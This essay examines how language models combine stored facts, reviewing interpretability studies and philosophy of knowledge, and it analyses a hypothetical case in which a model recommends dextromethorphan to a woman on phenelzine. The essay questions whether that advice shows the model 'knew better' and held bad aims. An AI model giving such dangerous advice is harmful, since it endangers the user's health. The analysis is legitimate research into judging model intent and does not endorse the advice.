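To read a hidden state, the researchers copied it into a different prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. If the copied state represents John Lennon, the model tends to continue with a description of him. When models answered correctly, this technique found the bridge entity, such as John Lennon, in the hidden state at the end of the first hop in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. The final answer generally appeared only in higher layers. When models failed, the technique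 found the bridge almost as often, in 41% to 78% of cases. So in many failures the model had identified John Lennon but still did not get to the second fact, that his wife was Yoko Ono.

Biran and colleagues think the bridge, here "Lennon", often forms too late. If the network stores the fact about Lennon's spouse mainly in layers below the one where "Lennon" appears, the forward pass has already gone past those layers. Their direct evidence for lateness is thin. In the smaller Llama 3 model, the bridge first appeared around layer 12 in failures and around layer 9 in successes. The differences in the other models were smaller, and in two of the six models the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failures.

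Their other experiment supports the idea better. They took a hidden state from a higher layer, put it back into a lower layer at the same point in the text, and let the model continue from there. This "back-patching" lets the lower layers process information from the higher layers without adding any new facts. It corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the point in the text.

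Those figures are best read as upper limits. Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has almost 500 pairs, so some may have succeeded by luck. Choosing the right pair also required knowing the answer. But where the repair was genuine, the network already held both facts and could retrieve each of them, and it failed only because it had too few layers left to retrieve the second.

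### Longer chains and early answers

The two-stage account may not extend to questions with more hops. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same technique to questions with up to four hops. If a model works through a chain one link at a time, the first bridge should appear in lower layers than the final answer. But on four-hop questions that the smaller Llama 3 model answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge at layer 5.6.

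Liu and colleagues found no such inversion in two-hop questions. Evidence from longer questions is also uneven. In GPT-J, an older and weaker model, the average for the final answer on four-hop questions stayed well above the average for the first bridge, but only 42 questions qualified for that comparison.

Their explanation is that a model doesn't recall facts in a strict chain. The words of the question together activate many associated items in the low layers, sometimes including the final answer, and attention in the higher layers selects among them. An answer that appears this early is something like a hunch. Disrupting early activity at the end of the question harmed GPT-J's answers more than disrupting it at the question's starting point. The effect was much weaker for Llama, so the stronger model seems to rely less on these early answers.

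When an answer appears before its bridge, the model might also have taken a shortcut, moving straight from "Scarlett Johansson" to "United States". Liu and colleagues accept this possibility and treat shortcuts as cases in which the hunch determines the answer.

They also locate the failures differently. When a model knows each fact but fails to combine them, they find that its lower layers recall the later facts too weakly, or that its higher layers fail to pick out the answer from the other candidates. How strongly a model recalls a fact depends on the wording around it, so it may recall a fact easily when asked about it directly but only weakly when the fact is part of a longer question.

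### Facts that a model learned apart

Balesni and colleagues trained models on invented spouses and birthplaces, and found that models that had learned both facts did no better than chance at combining them. They argue that retrieving the first fact too late can't be the only obstacle. If a network stored facts in random layers, then half the time the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second, and models should still combine facts in about half of cases.

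The fine-tuning gave the models a good chance to learn to combine facts. The data covered 693 chains of characters and cities. For 450 of them, the models practised the two-hop question as well as the single hops, both with and without a chain of thought. For the other 243, they learned only the single hops, in 30 wordings, and first saw the two-hop question when they were tested. Without a chain of thought, they failed on these new questions. In the two open models, whose probabilities the experimenters could inspect, the correct city was no more probable than a city taken at random from the other answers.

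Two attempts to fix the problem also failed. In one, the experimenters put the facts in the right order by teaching the first hops to the lower layers of a Llama model and the second hops to higher layers. In the other, they rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge at the right point in the question. The model learned to do this for the characters used in this training, but not for the rest.

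Later papers still cite this work under an earlier title, *The Two-Hop Curse*, as showing that models cannot combine facts they learned separately. The current version does not support that broad a claim. When only the first fact was invented and the second came from the model's original training, Llama got about 20% of two-hop questions right across 17 sets of invented facts. It knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it still missed roughly 70% of the questions for which it knew both facts. But its right answers could not have come from a shortcut, because nobody had written about the invented characters before. Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models are "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning.

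Balesni and colleagues speculate that the total failures arise because the bridge has to play two roles. A model that learns that Russ is married to Hay learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to start from "Hay" as an input. The network may represent Hay differently in each role, so that the second lookup cannot use the result of the first. A chain of thought removes the problem, because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back. This explanation leaves open why a single real fact should help.

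*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, from August 2026, describes a very similar fault in a small eight-layer model trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. The model also practised two-hop questions that used 95% of those facts, while the other 5% appeared only on their own. It learned to answer new two-hop questions whenever it had practised combining the second fact with others, and eventually it could do this without practice combining the first fact. But if the second fact had only appeared alone, the model failed, and longer training did not help.

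By layer 5 the model represented the bridge correctly, whichever fact it came from, but the upper layers then failed to use it. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers only turn that answer into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge, so the upper layers must look up the answer. They had never learned to do this for facts that had only appeared alone. The model's performance improved substantially when the experimenters gave the upper layers extra training on those facts, presented as hidden states, without any two-hop questions.

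### Practice in combining facts

Longer chains require much more practice of this kind. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on invented relations among 500 people, such as who is whose instructor. After 20,000 practice questions, the model answered new two-hop questions almost perfectly. Three-hop questions took ten times as much practice, and four-hop questions took a hundred times as much.

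The cause was the number of possible combinations. With 20 relations, each person starts 400 two-hop paths, 8,000 three-hop paths and 160,000 four-hop paths. When Yao and colleagues used the same relations for the first two hops of every four-hop question, the original 20,000 questions were enough. Teaching short chains before long ones also cut the number of questions needed for four hops from 100 times the original to five times.

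Longer chains also need more layers. Inside the model that had learned four-hop questions, each bridge mattered most in higher layers than the one before. Yao and colleagues prove that some growth in depth is unavoidable. Let k be the number of hops, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads in each layer, d the length of a hidden state, and p the number of bits in each of its entries. Then, for some sets of relations,

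L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The proof depends on the order of the words. "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" states the relations first and the person last, so the model processes the relations before it knows whom they concern. Whatever it works out about them has to reach the last few tokens through the attention heads, which can carry at most 4LHpd bits. Those bits must be enough to tell apart all the different results that chains of k relations can produce. For some sets of relations that takes at least k/2 bits, and rearranging gives the bound. (The proof assumes that the pattern of attention does not depend on which person the question names.)

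The theorem shows that depth must grow with the number of hops, but it cannot explain why real models fail. For the smallest GPT-2, with 16 bits per entry, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the bound requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. A model that fails at two or three hops has presumably not learned to use the layers it has.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* supports the same conclusion, using text closer to ordinary prose. Its small models trained on plain biographies of everyone. For everyone except a held-out group, the training data also included text that connected them with facts about their friends and enemies. The best of nine mixtures of such text raised accuracy on two-hop questions about these people from almost nothing to 76%. None of the mixtures helped with the held-out people, whose facts the models almost never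 combined.

Text that named the friend in the middle did not help by itself, but text that left the friend out brought accuracy to 54%. This makes the 76% look less impressive, because a model that has read about a person together with a friend's birthday may just remember the association. The experimenters suspect that the extra text created links about particular people and did not teach a general method. If frontier models learn in a similar way, that would fit the SOCRATES results, since ordinary prose often connects two facts through a country but seldom through a year.

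Memory cannot be the only difficulty, because the models that Allen-Zhu trained failed even with the birth years in the prompt. When no other text intervened, every model could repeat a year stated directly in the prompt at least 99% of the time, so the failures came from the extra step of combining facts. Training on a trillion tokens of web text had not taught the models to do this reliably.

Ordinary text seems to teach the linking step slowly. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in training, because later training tends to improve skills a model already has and seldom adds new ones. Larger models eventually learn the step, as the ImplicitHop results with facts in the prompt showed.

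### Looped transformers and GPT-6 Astra

The August study also tested a more radical repair, which made the top four layers of the network identical to the bottom four, so that the model in effect ran the same four layers twice. The upper layers could then use any lookup that the lower layers had learned. This design, called a looped transformer, builds in roughly what Biran and colleagues did manually when they put a late hidden state back into an early layer.

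The loop largely fixed the failure. The model now answered 97% of questions correctly when its training had combined only the first fact with others, and 84% when it had combined neither fact. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, the scores were 79% and 66%. The loop also gave the bridge a form that the next lookup could use. The similarity between the bridge halfway up the network and the same item as an ordinary input rose from about 0 to 0.81, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means pointing in the same direction.

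GPT-6 Astra's skill at latent reasoning may come partly from a looped architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used looped transformers in Astra. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* infers from press reports that the model can probably apply the same forward pass to an input several times before it produces a token. Fortune also reported that several AI safety experts feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

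Subramani, who wrote the riddles about Belgrade's airport, suggests that looping explains Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Each loop gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers, and a hidden state carries far more information back to those layers than a single written token could. Subramani was puzzled that Astra's maximum number of sequential steps before it writes a token is apparently less than twice GPT-4's. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence and denies that looping is the cause. Subramani considers this hardly an explanation, because some specific mechanism must allow the extra retrievals.

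Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, is more sceptical that loops are special. Reusing a layer adds computation before the next token, but so does adding an ordinary layer, and a company could get the same effect by building a larger model. The work of Yao and colleagues lends this some support. If the number of hops that a model can manage grows in line with its depth, then doubling the depth could take it from two or three hops to four or five with no help from a loop. (This is only a rough comparison, because the factor of two relates Astra to GPT-4 and not to Sol.)

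Looping seems a plausible partial explanation. It fixed the relevant kind of failure in the August study, but that study used an eight-layer network that passed through the loop only once. Astra probably also differs from Sol in its training data and much else, so a convincing test would need two large models that differ only in the loop.

### Looking inside the phenelzine case

Suppose the investigator has a record of the network's activity when the model chose the cough syrup. Any of four faults could have produced the model's reply, and they have different consequences for the argument that the model knew better.

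The network may never have represented MAO inhibitors, since nothing in the woman's question prompts it to identify the class of her antidepressant. In that case the model did not know that the syrup would endanger her. Even step 1 is true only in the sense that the model would have answered correctly if someone had asked. This would be a good defence, but it is hard to establish. The technique that Biran and colleagues used missed the bridge for a quarter to a half of the questions that models answered correctly, so failing to find it is only weak evidence that it was absent.

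If the drug class did appear, but only above the layers that hold the interaction, the model still never reached the conclusion, though writing "phenelzine is an MAO inhibitor" would probably have been enough. The Codex conditions are especially harsh on such a model because they count latent abilities that directly modifying the network brings out. Back-patching is such a modification, so the model could count as "capable" of recognising the danger even if its forward pass had no means of doing so.

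A bridge that forms in time but goes unused looks more incriminating. The investigator would find "MAO inhibitor" active in the network just as the model recommended dextromethorphan, and might well conclude that the model recognized the danger and recommended the drug anyway. But the small model in the August study was in the same state whenever it failed on a second fact that it had seen only on its own. It had learned both facts and represented the bridge correctly, but its upper layers could not look up the second fact. To support step 3, the investigator has to find a representation of the danger itself, not just of the drug class.

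In Biran and colleagues' study, the correct final answer could still be read from the models' hidden states in 33% to 65% of the cases they got wrong. A model that represented "dangerous combination" and recommended the syrup anyway would be much harder to excuse. Investigators should still be cautious, because the technique makes many attempts to read each hidden state and counts a single success as enough. The early answers that Liu and colleagues found are another reason for caution, since an answer can appear through association before the model has inferred anything.

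The fault may instead lie in how the model stored the interaction. The model might recall it when asked "May people on MAO inhibitors take dextromethorphan?" but not when asked for a cough remedy. Models that learn that A is B often fail to learn that B is A, a weakness that researchers call the reversal curse. A model that learned the interaction as a fact about MAO inhibitors might likewise fail to recall it when starting from dextromethorphan. Step 1 would then be in doubt, because the investigator's questions named the drug class, a cue that the woman's message lacked. Asking "Who should avoid dextromethorphan?" might have produced a different answer, and it isn't obvious which question measures what the model knew.

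## Logical omniscience and the limits of closure

People also fail to combine facts they know. In *Prior Analytics*, Aristotle describes a man who knows that every mule is sterile and that the animal in front of him is a mule, yet thinks the animal is pregnant. The man has not contradicted himself, because he does not know that this animal is sterile "unless he considers the two propositions together".

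Aristotle explains the case by separating three senses of "to know": knowing a general rule, knowing the particular fact it applies to, and exercising that knowledge at the time. The man knows the rule about mules and that this is a mule, but isn't exercising that knowledge when he predicts a foal. Someone who quizzed him afterwards about mules would get two correct answers and could easily conclude that he had known better. The investigator in the phenelzine case is in much the same position.

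### The standard logic of knowledge

The logic of knowledge that most researchers use cannot represent Aristotle's man. It goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) and starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. An agent's information rules out some worlds and leaves others open. If a model has no information about the woman's age, for example, she is 30 in some of its open worlds and 70 in others. The agent knows a proposition if it is true in every open world.

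Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, state two principles that hold under this definition. One is an axiom:

K(p → q) and K(p) together imply K(q)

The other is a rule: if p is a theorem of logic, then K(p). Both are easy to check. If p → q and p are true in every open world, then so is q. A theorem is true in every world, so it is true in all the open ones.

These principles are enough to prove step 3 of the knew-better argument. As before, p and q are the two facts about drugs and r is the danger to the woman.

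- (a) p → (q → r) is a theorem, because p and q together imply r.
- (b) K(p → (q → r)), from (a) by the rule.
- (c) K(p), from the investigator's questions.
- (d) K(q → r), from (b) and (c) by the axiom.
- (e) K(q), from the investigator's questions.
- (f) K(r), from (d) and (e) by the axiom.

Unfortunately, the derivation works for any number of premises, however many steps separate them from the conclusion. An agent in this logic knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. If Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) follows from the axioms of arithmetic, then everyone who knows the axioms knows the conjecture. Halpern and Pucella point out that the logic is also useless for some questions in computer security, because security may depend on an attacker being unable to factor a large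 number, and a logically omniscient attacker would already know the factors.

So the standard logic supports step 3, but only by crediting agents with far too much knowledge. It is still useful for describing the information an agent holds, as opposed to what the agent has done with it. A model's implicit knowledge is everything that follows logically from what it knows, whether or not it could work it out. The model that recommended the syrup implicitly knew of the danger, but it implicitly knew every theorem in the same sense, so implicit knowledge can hardly be evidence that its aims were bad.

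Defending omniscience as an ideal that real reasoners approach would not help the knew-better argument, because step 3 is about what the model knew, not what a perfect reasoner would have known in its place. Dogramaci, in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, also argues that this defence fails on any interpretation of "ideally rational".

Replacing knowledge with degrees of belief doesn't remove the problem either. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine that Professor Moriarty gives John Watson a difficult logic problem and threatens to set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. It is obviously rational for Watson to look. But standard decision theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including the solution to this problem.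 Watson is therefore already certain of the answer, and even the small effort of reading the note would be wasted. On a theory like this, a chain of thought could never help a model with a purely logical problem.

Sometimes an agent misses a consequence because it lacks a concept. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about William III, king of England in the 1690s. William knew that England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of a nuclear war. In the standard logic, he still knew that England either could or could not avoid a nuclear war with France, because that is a logical truth. Lacking a concept doesn't excuse the model in the phenelzine case, since it could answer questions about MAO inhibitors and dextromethorphan. If it missed a consequence, it did so in the same way as Aristotle's man.

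### Three closure principles

Philosophers who reject omniscience usually keep some weaker closure principle, because deduction can obviously extend what people know. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* describes several versions. The table gives three of them for a single premise, strongest first.

| Closure principle | An agent knows q if it |
|---|---|
| Under entailment | knows p, and p entails q |
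| Under known entailment | knows p, and knows that p entails q |
| Under competent deduction | knows p, competently deduces q from p, and so comes to believe q, while still knowing p |

Closure under entailment makes Hintikka's agents omniscient. Closure under known entailment seems more reasonable, but it also has exceptions. Someone may know p and know that p entails q but not yet have inferred q, or "connected the dots", in the words of a paper at Minds Online, a web conference on the philosophy of mind. Alspector-Kelly adds that the person might believe q for a bad reason, such as wishful thinking, and so not know it. Closure under competent deduction avoids both problems by requiring the person to infer q from p and to believe q because of that inference. The wording in the table follows John Hawthorne (2004). Timothy Williamson proposed a similar principle in 2000, without the condition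 that the person still knows p at the end.

The knew-better argument depends on closure under entailment, the principle that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. It needs this principle because steps 1 and 2 do not show that the model knew of the implication, let alone that it deduced anything.

An investigator can't reliably test for known entailment by asking the model whether the two facts together imply that a woman on phenelzine should avoid the syrup. The question puts the premises side by side and names the conclusion, so a model that answers "yes" may be making the inference for the first time. Aristotle's man would presumably also say "yes" if asked whether the two facts about mules ruled out a foal.

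Closure under competent deduction supports step 3 if the model deduced the danger before it recommended the syrup, but whether it did is the point in dispute. An investigator who wants to use the principle must first find the deduction, perhaps in a chain of thought. The principle then adds very little, because a sentence such as "this syrup would be dangerous for her" in the model's own writing is already direct evidence for step 3.

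On a popular variant, an agent who knows p and knows that p entails q either knows q or is "in a position to know" it. This is much easier to accept, but a model that was merely in a position to know about the danger may deserve criticism for failing to work it out, which is quite a different charge from recommending the syrup despite knowing about the danger.

The phenelzine argument also needs a principle that covers several premises at once, and such a principle faces a further difficulty because small risks of error add up. If each of n premises has probability 1 − e, the probability that they are all true may be as low as 1 − ne. Alspector-Kelly gives the example of an author who knows each of the thousands of claims in a book, yet concedes that at least one of them is probably wrong. With two premises at 95% each, the conjunction is at least 90% probable, so the difficulty barely affects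 the phenelzine case. With six such premises, the probability may be as low as 70%, and it would be rash to say that a model knew the conclusion even if it had deduced it correctly.

Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick went further and denied that knowledge is closed even for someone who makes the deduction. In Dretske's best-known example, a zoo visitor looks at an animal in the zebra paddock and knows that it is a zebra. It follows that the animal is not a mule in disguise. But a well-disguised mule would look just the same, so Dretske concludes that the visitor does not know that the animal isn't one. Nozick reaches similar verdicts because he holds, roughly, that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it had been false.

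This matters little to the knew-better argument. If Dretske and Nozick are right, step 3 has one more way to fail, but it already has other problems. Their counterexamples also depend on conclusions that would seem just as true if they were false, and the danger of the syrup isn't such a conclusion. If the two drugs had been safe together, the pharmacology textbooks would presumably have reported no interaction, and a model trained on them would not have deduced one. So even on Nozick's account, a model that deduced the danger would know about it. And if a model fully believed the syrup was dangerous, arguing that its belief fell slightly short of knowledge would be a weak defence.

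### Having a belief and being ready to form one

A model that never formed the belief has a much better defence. The philosopher Robert Audi distinguishes dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A dispositional belief is one that a person already has but isn't currently thinking about, such as where they went to school. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also calls this a standing belief. A disposition to believe is only a readiness to form a belief when the occasion arises.

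A person might know that a number is divisible by 3 whenever the sum of its digits is. If asked whether 417 is divisible by 3, they will add 4, 1 and 7, get 12, and say yes. They were ready to believe this all along, but unless they had considered the question before, they probably had no belief about it until they did the sum.

Direct questions are bad at separating these two states, since the person gives the right answer either way. Suppose that the investigator asks whether phenelzine and dextromethorphan are safe together, and the model says that they are not. Training may have stored this interaction in the network directly. In that case the model had something like a standing belief, and its mistake was a failure to recall it. Or the model may have worked out the answer from the drug class when the investigator asked. Then it had only a disposition to believe, and nobody had triggered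 it when the woman wrote in. (The distinction does not require that language models have beliefs in any rich sense. It is enough that a network can store some facts and can produce others that it hasn't stored.)

Some philosophers think that believing something is just having certain dispositions. I don't think they have to give up Audi's distinction, and the entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests why.

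The entry lists several dispositions of someone who believes P, including a disposition to assent to Q on being shown that P implies Q. That disposition is part of believing P, so it can't by itself amount to believing Q. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, often hold that reflecting on premises typically causes a belief in what follows from them, which means the belief need not exist before the reflection.

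### Why obvious steps do not stay obvious

Audi's distinction can seem too strict. Hardly anyone has considered whether Ronald McDonald was ever president of the United States (an example from the Open Encyclopedia), but it would be odd to say that people have no view on this until asked. A natural compromise is that agents know the obvious consequences of what they know, including those they have never considered, but may miss the rest. This would rescue step 3, since the inference about the cough syrup looks about as obvious as an inference can be.

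The trouble is that obvious steps add up to conclusions that are not obvious. Elga and Rayo illustrate this with a bet. Watson can pay £5 for a ticket that will be worth £100 if a certain sentence is true. Let S mean that it is sunny and W that it is windy. The sentence is

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

Few people can tell at a glance whether to take the bet, though each step in working it out is easy. "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is, and "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is. The sentence is therefore equivalent to "it is sunny, it is windy, and it is not both", which is impossible, so the ticket is worthless.

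The general argument takes only a few lines. Let c(A) be an agent's confidence in a sentence A. If A entails B, the agent respects the entailment when c(A) ≤ c(B). It would be irrational, for example, to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Now take a chain of sentences in which each obviously entails the next. An agent that respects every obvious entailment must have

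c(A₁) ≤ c(A₂) ≤ … ≤ c(Aₙ)

and therefore c(A₁) ≤ c(Aₙ), however hard it is to see that the first sentence entails the last. Since many difficult proofs consist entirely of obvious steps, an agent that respects all the obvious entailments must respect a great many difficult ones too.

Bjerring and Skipper's *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* proves a similar result for belief. If an agent believes every trivial consequence of its beliefs, then it believes the trivial consequences of those consequences, and so on until it believes everything a chain of trivial steps can reach. The compromise therefore implies the omniscience it was supposed to avoid.

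Elga and Rayo's example of Gottlob Frege shows how much this would demand of a real person. Frege invented a logical system and understood it very well, but he did not realise that it contained a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him in 1902. If Frege had known every obvious consequence of what he knew, he would already have known about the contradiction.

Every reasoner who falls short of omniscience therefore misses something obvious. The philosopher Mark Jago calls such cases epistemic oversights and accepts that they must exist, but argues that it is never determinate that an agent has any particular one. He compares this to a series of colour samples that changes gradually from red to another colour, in which nobody can identify the last red sample. If Jago is right, the defence in the phenelzine case has a problem, because it depends on the claim that the model missed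 this particular inference.

Bjerring and Skipper answer with a simple artificial agent. It believes only p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on, and it can apply modus ponens (the rule that takes you from p and p → q to q) only once. Since the agent must overlook some trivial consequence of its beliefs, and p₂ is the only one, it determinately does not believe p₂. Their reply seems right for language models as well. It may be hard to discover what a network represented, but Biran and colleagues, among others, have at least begun to look for the step where the inference failed.

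The chain argument shows that at least one link must fail between known premises and an unknown conclusion, but a long proof has many links. An agent could know 99% of the obvious consequences of what it knows and still be far from omniscient. The investigator can therefore still presume that models usually know what obviously follows from what they know, and that this model probably did too.

This form of argument is sensible, but it makes step 3 an estimate rather than a principle of logic, and the compositionality gap measures how often similar estimates are wrong. In the ImplicitHop tests, large open models that knew both facts still missed more than a third of the combinations, even though the questions asked for them. A presumption that is wrong that often can't justify a verdict about a model's aims.

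### Limits on steps and effort

Bjerring and Skipper's own solution separates what an agent believes from what it can infer. They write Bq for "the agent believes q" and ⟨n⟩Bq for "the agent believes q after some n steps of reasoning", where each step applies one rule from a fixed set. If q follows from the agent's beliefs within n steps, then ⟨n⟩Bq is true, but Bq may be false.

This blocks the collapse because every inference in a chain now counts as a step. Suppose an agent can reach p in one step and p → q in two. Modus ponens takes one more, so the agent can reach q in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. If it can take only three, it can't reach q, even though each step is trivial. In an earlier paper, Skipper, writing as Rasmussen, concludes that we cannot expect an agent with limited resources to obey any closure principle except the empty one that whoever knows p knows p.

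The solution also changes what we can conclude from a correct answer. Bjerring and Skipper call an agent logically competent if it can immediately say "yes" when asked about a trivial consequence of its beliefs. The agent need not have believed the answer beforehand, because the question prompts the inference. In their notation, a correct answer is evidence that ⟨n⟩Bq was true before the question, but it doesn't show whether Bq was.

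For a language model, n would have to be small without a chain of thought and much larger with one. But no single number fits the evidence very well. GPT-4o, for example, was far better at combining facts linked by a country than facts linked by a year. The same rule of inference seems to be far harder for a model to apply to some subjects than to others.

Christopher Cherniak's work offers a better fit, because it concerns memory as well as logic. *Minimal Rationality* (1986) asks a rational agent to make some of the useful inferences from its beliefs, but not all of them. Elga and Rayo also describe an earlier paper in which Cherniak argues that creatures with minds like ours face a hard search problem. They must quickly find the few memories that bear on their situation, so they need a small short-term store and methods of search that are fast because they are incomplete. Two facts could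 then sit in long-term memory for years without ever meeting. (Elga and Rayo develop the thought into a theory of fragmented belief, on which an agent can use a piece of information in some situations and not in others.)

Computer scientists have tried changing the definition of knowledge. Halpern and Pucella review four approaches, two of which lead to conflicting conclusions about the cough syrup. In a logic of awareness, an agent knows something only if it is true in every open world and the agent is also aware of it. If awareness means that the matter has come up, the model did not know that the syrup was dangerous, because the woman never asked about interactions and the model may not have raised them either. In a logic of algorithmic knowledge, an agent knows whatever its algorithm answers "yes" to. If the model would have said "yes" when asked whether the syrup was dangerous, it knew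 that the syrup was dangerous even though nobody asked.

The mathematics cannot settle which verdict is right. In the least restrictive setting, each of the four approaches can represent an agent that knows any finite list of sentences without having to know what follows from them. Deciding which sentences belong on the list still requires a judgment based on evidence about the particular model.

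Elga and Rayo treat thinking as an action that takes effort and can bring benefits, rather than setting a limit on how much an agent can reason. Watson can accept Moriarty's bet, decline it or think it over, and thinking it over is rational if the expected gain is worth the effort. They acknowledge that deciding whether to think also takes thought, and so does deciding whether to think about that. At some point an agent has to choose without first weighing the effort of choosing. The phenelzine case raises a similar problem, because a model could hardly judge whether it was worth checking for drug interactions unless it had already considered that there might be one.

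### Why a two-hop failure is an extreme case

Closure under entailment fails for a model that knows who sang a song and who the singer's mother was, but cannot name the mother of the song's singer. It also fails for a mathematician who knows the axioms of arithmetic but can't settle Goldbach's conjecture. Nobody thinks less of the mathematician, because settling the conjecture may take an enormously long proof, whereas the model has missed a conclusion one short inference away from two facts it can recite.

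The model also missed the inference when asked. Aristotle's man "has not previously considered the particular question", and might well correct himself if asked. Bjerring and Skipper's competent agents would do so by definition. A model that answers both hops correctly but gets the combination wrong fails their test of competence, so its n is effectively zero for facts of that kind when it doesn't use a chain of thought. They mention n = 0 only as a limiting case, in which no consequence counts as trivial.

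The failure in the phenelzine case may be the more ordinary, Aristotelian kind, since nobody asked the model the question about the two drugs.

Counting steps may also misdescribe what goes wrong. Bjerring and Skipper's logic treats an agent's beliefs as available premises and counts only the applications of rules. But the ImplicitHop models had no trouble with two hops when the prompt contained both facts. They mainly struggled to bring the premises together from memory, and Aristotle attributed the man's mistake about the mule to a similar failure.

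## Information available in one situation and not in another

The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs could not all be true. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis explained that he had never believed the contradiction itself. His beliefs came in overlapping fragments, and "different fragments came into action in different situations".

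Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how someone like this would behave. If a stranger on Nassau Street asks him which way is north, he points across the street. On the train, he points along the tracks. No single map of Princeton would let an observer predict both answers. Egan prefers to think of him as having an atlas and using different pages in different places.

Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) used the same idea against logical omniscience. He kept the possible worlds of the standard logic but allowed a person to have several sets of them at once, each guiding a different kind of behaviour. On this view, a model might know in one fragment that phenelzine is an MAO inhibitor and in another that people on MAO inhibitors must not take dextromethorphan, without knowing in either that the syrup would endanger the woman.

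### Access tables

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, begin with the reverse phone book, which computer hackers prized in the early 1980s. It has the same listings as an ordinary phone book, but ordered by number instead of name. A hacker could use it to find out in seconds who had the number 545-3899. With an ordinary phone book, he would have had to read through hundreds of pages.

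Human memory has the same feature. Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows her, he immediately says that she's the person in 23-H. If someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't answer. It is hard to say whether Jack believes that she lives there, because if he does, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should fail at both.

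Elga and Rayo also ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people get stuck, although they know that "dreamt" is a word and know how to spell it. If someone had told them the answer beforehand, they might have thought they already knew it. When they solve the puzzle, information they already had becomes available for a new purpose.

Elga and Rayo describe such minds with an access table, which lists the information available to an agent in each kind of situation. One row of Jack's table covers being given a name and asked for the apartment, and it includes his neighbour's address. Another row covers being given the apartment and asked for the name, and it contains no useful information.

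Information counts as available if the agent can use it immediately, even if the agent has to work it out on the spot. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with bookshop customers, who care how fast a book arrives and not whether it was in a warehouse or printed to order. An access table therefore records only what the agent could use, and doesn't mark Audi's distinction between having a belief and being ready to form one.

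In their later paper, Elga and Rayo give each row its own set of probabilities and add a rule for choosing. Write P_c(w) for the probability that an agent in situation c gives to a possible world w, and U(a, w) for how good the result of action a would be in that world. The agent should choose the action with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P_c(w) × U(a, w)

where the sum runs over all the worlds. This is the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility, except that the probabilities come from the row for the situation in which the agent is choosing. Information from other rows doesn't count, however easily the agent could have used it there.

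Egan tells a true story that shows why this is a sensible way to judge people. A friend was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the power to the house went out, so the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer instead. The friend knew that computers need electricity, and was embarrassed when nothing happened. But nobody would conclude that the friend wanted to sit in front of a dead computer. The trip made sense given the information the friend was using, and the fault was in not using the relevant knowledge the friend already had.

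### An access table for the phenelzine case

Suppose the woman asked about her cough while the model was helping her pack for a holiday, some time after she had mentioned phenelzine. The table below has four rows for the model. All the entries are imaginary, and the percentages are the probabilities the model assigns to the syrup being dangerous for her.

| Situation | Information available (invented) | Danger (invented) | Did it know of the danger? |
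|---|---|---|---|
| Asked each fact alone | Phenelzine's drug class, or the rule about MAO inhibitors | Does not come up | It knew only the premises |
| Asked if the two drugs are safe together, without reasoning | A vague association between the drugs and harm | 60% | It suspected |
| Asked the same question, with reasoning | Both facts and what follows from them | 99% | Yes |
| Giving advice in the middle of the task | Phenelzine treats depression, and dextromethorphan relieves coughs | 0.1% | No |

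(The top row is really two rows, because each question brings up a different fact.)

"Did it know?" has a different answer in each situation, and none is more correct than the others. But the model chose the syrup in only one of these situations, the middle of the task. The investigator's two questions belong to the top row.

The choice rule shows how much depends on this. Suppose the model cares about nothing except the woman's welfare. It values the relief from the syrup at 10 and a dangerous reaction at −1,000. Honey is harmless but works less well, so it is worth 6. If p is the probability of danger, the expected value of the syrup is

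10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p

The syrup is worth more than 6 whenever p is below about 0.4%. In the middle of the task, p is 0.1%, so the syrup is worth about 9 and the model recommends it. When p is 60% or 99%, the syrup's value is hugely negative and the model recommends honey. The model gives the harmful advice with the same benevolent aims that lead it to give excellent advice in the other situations.

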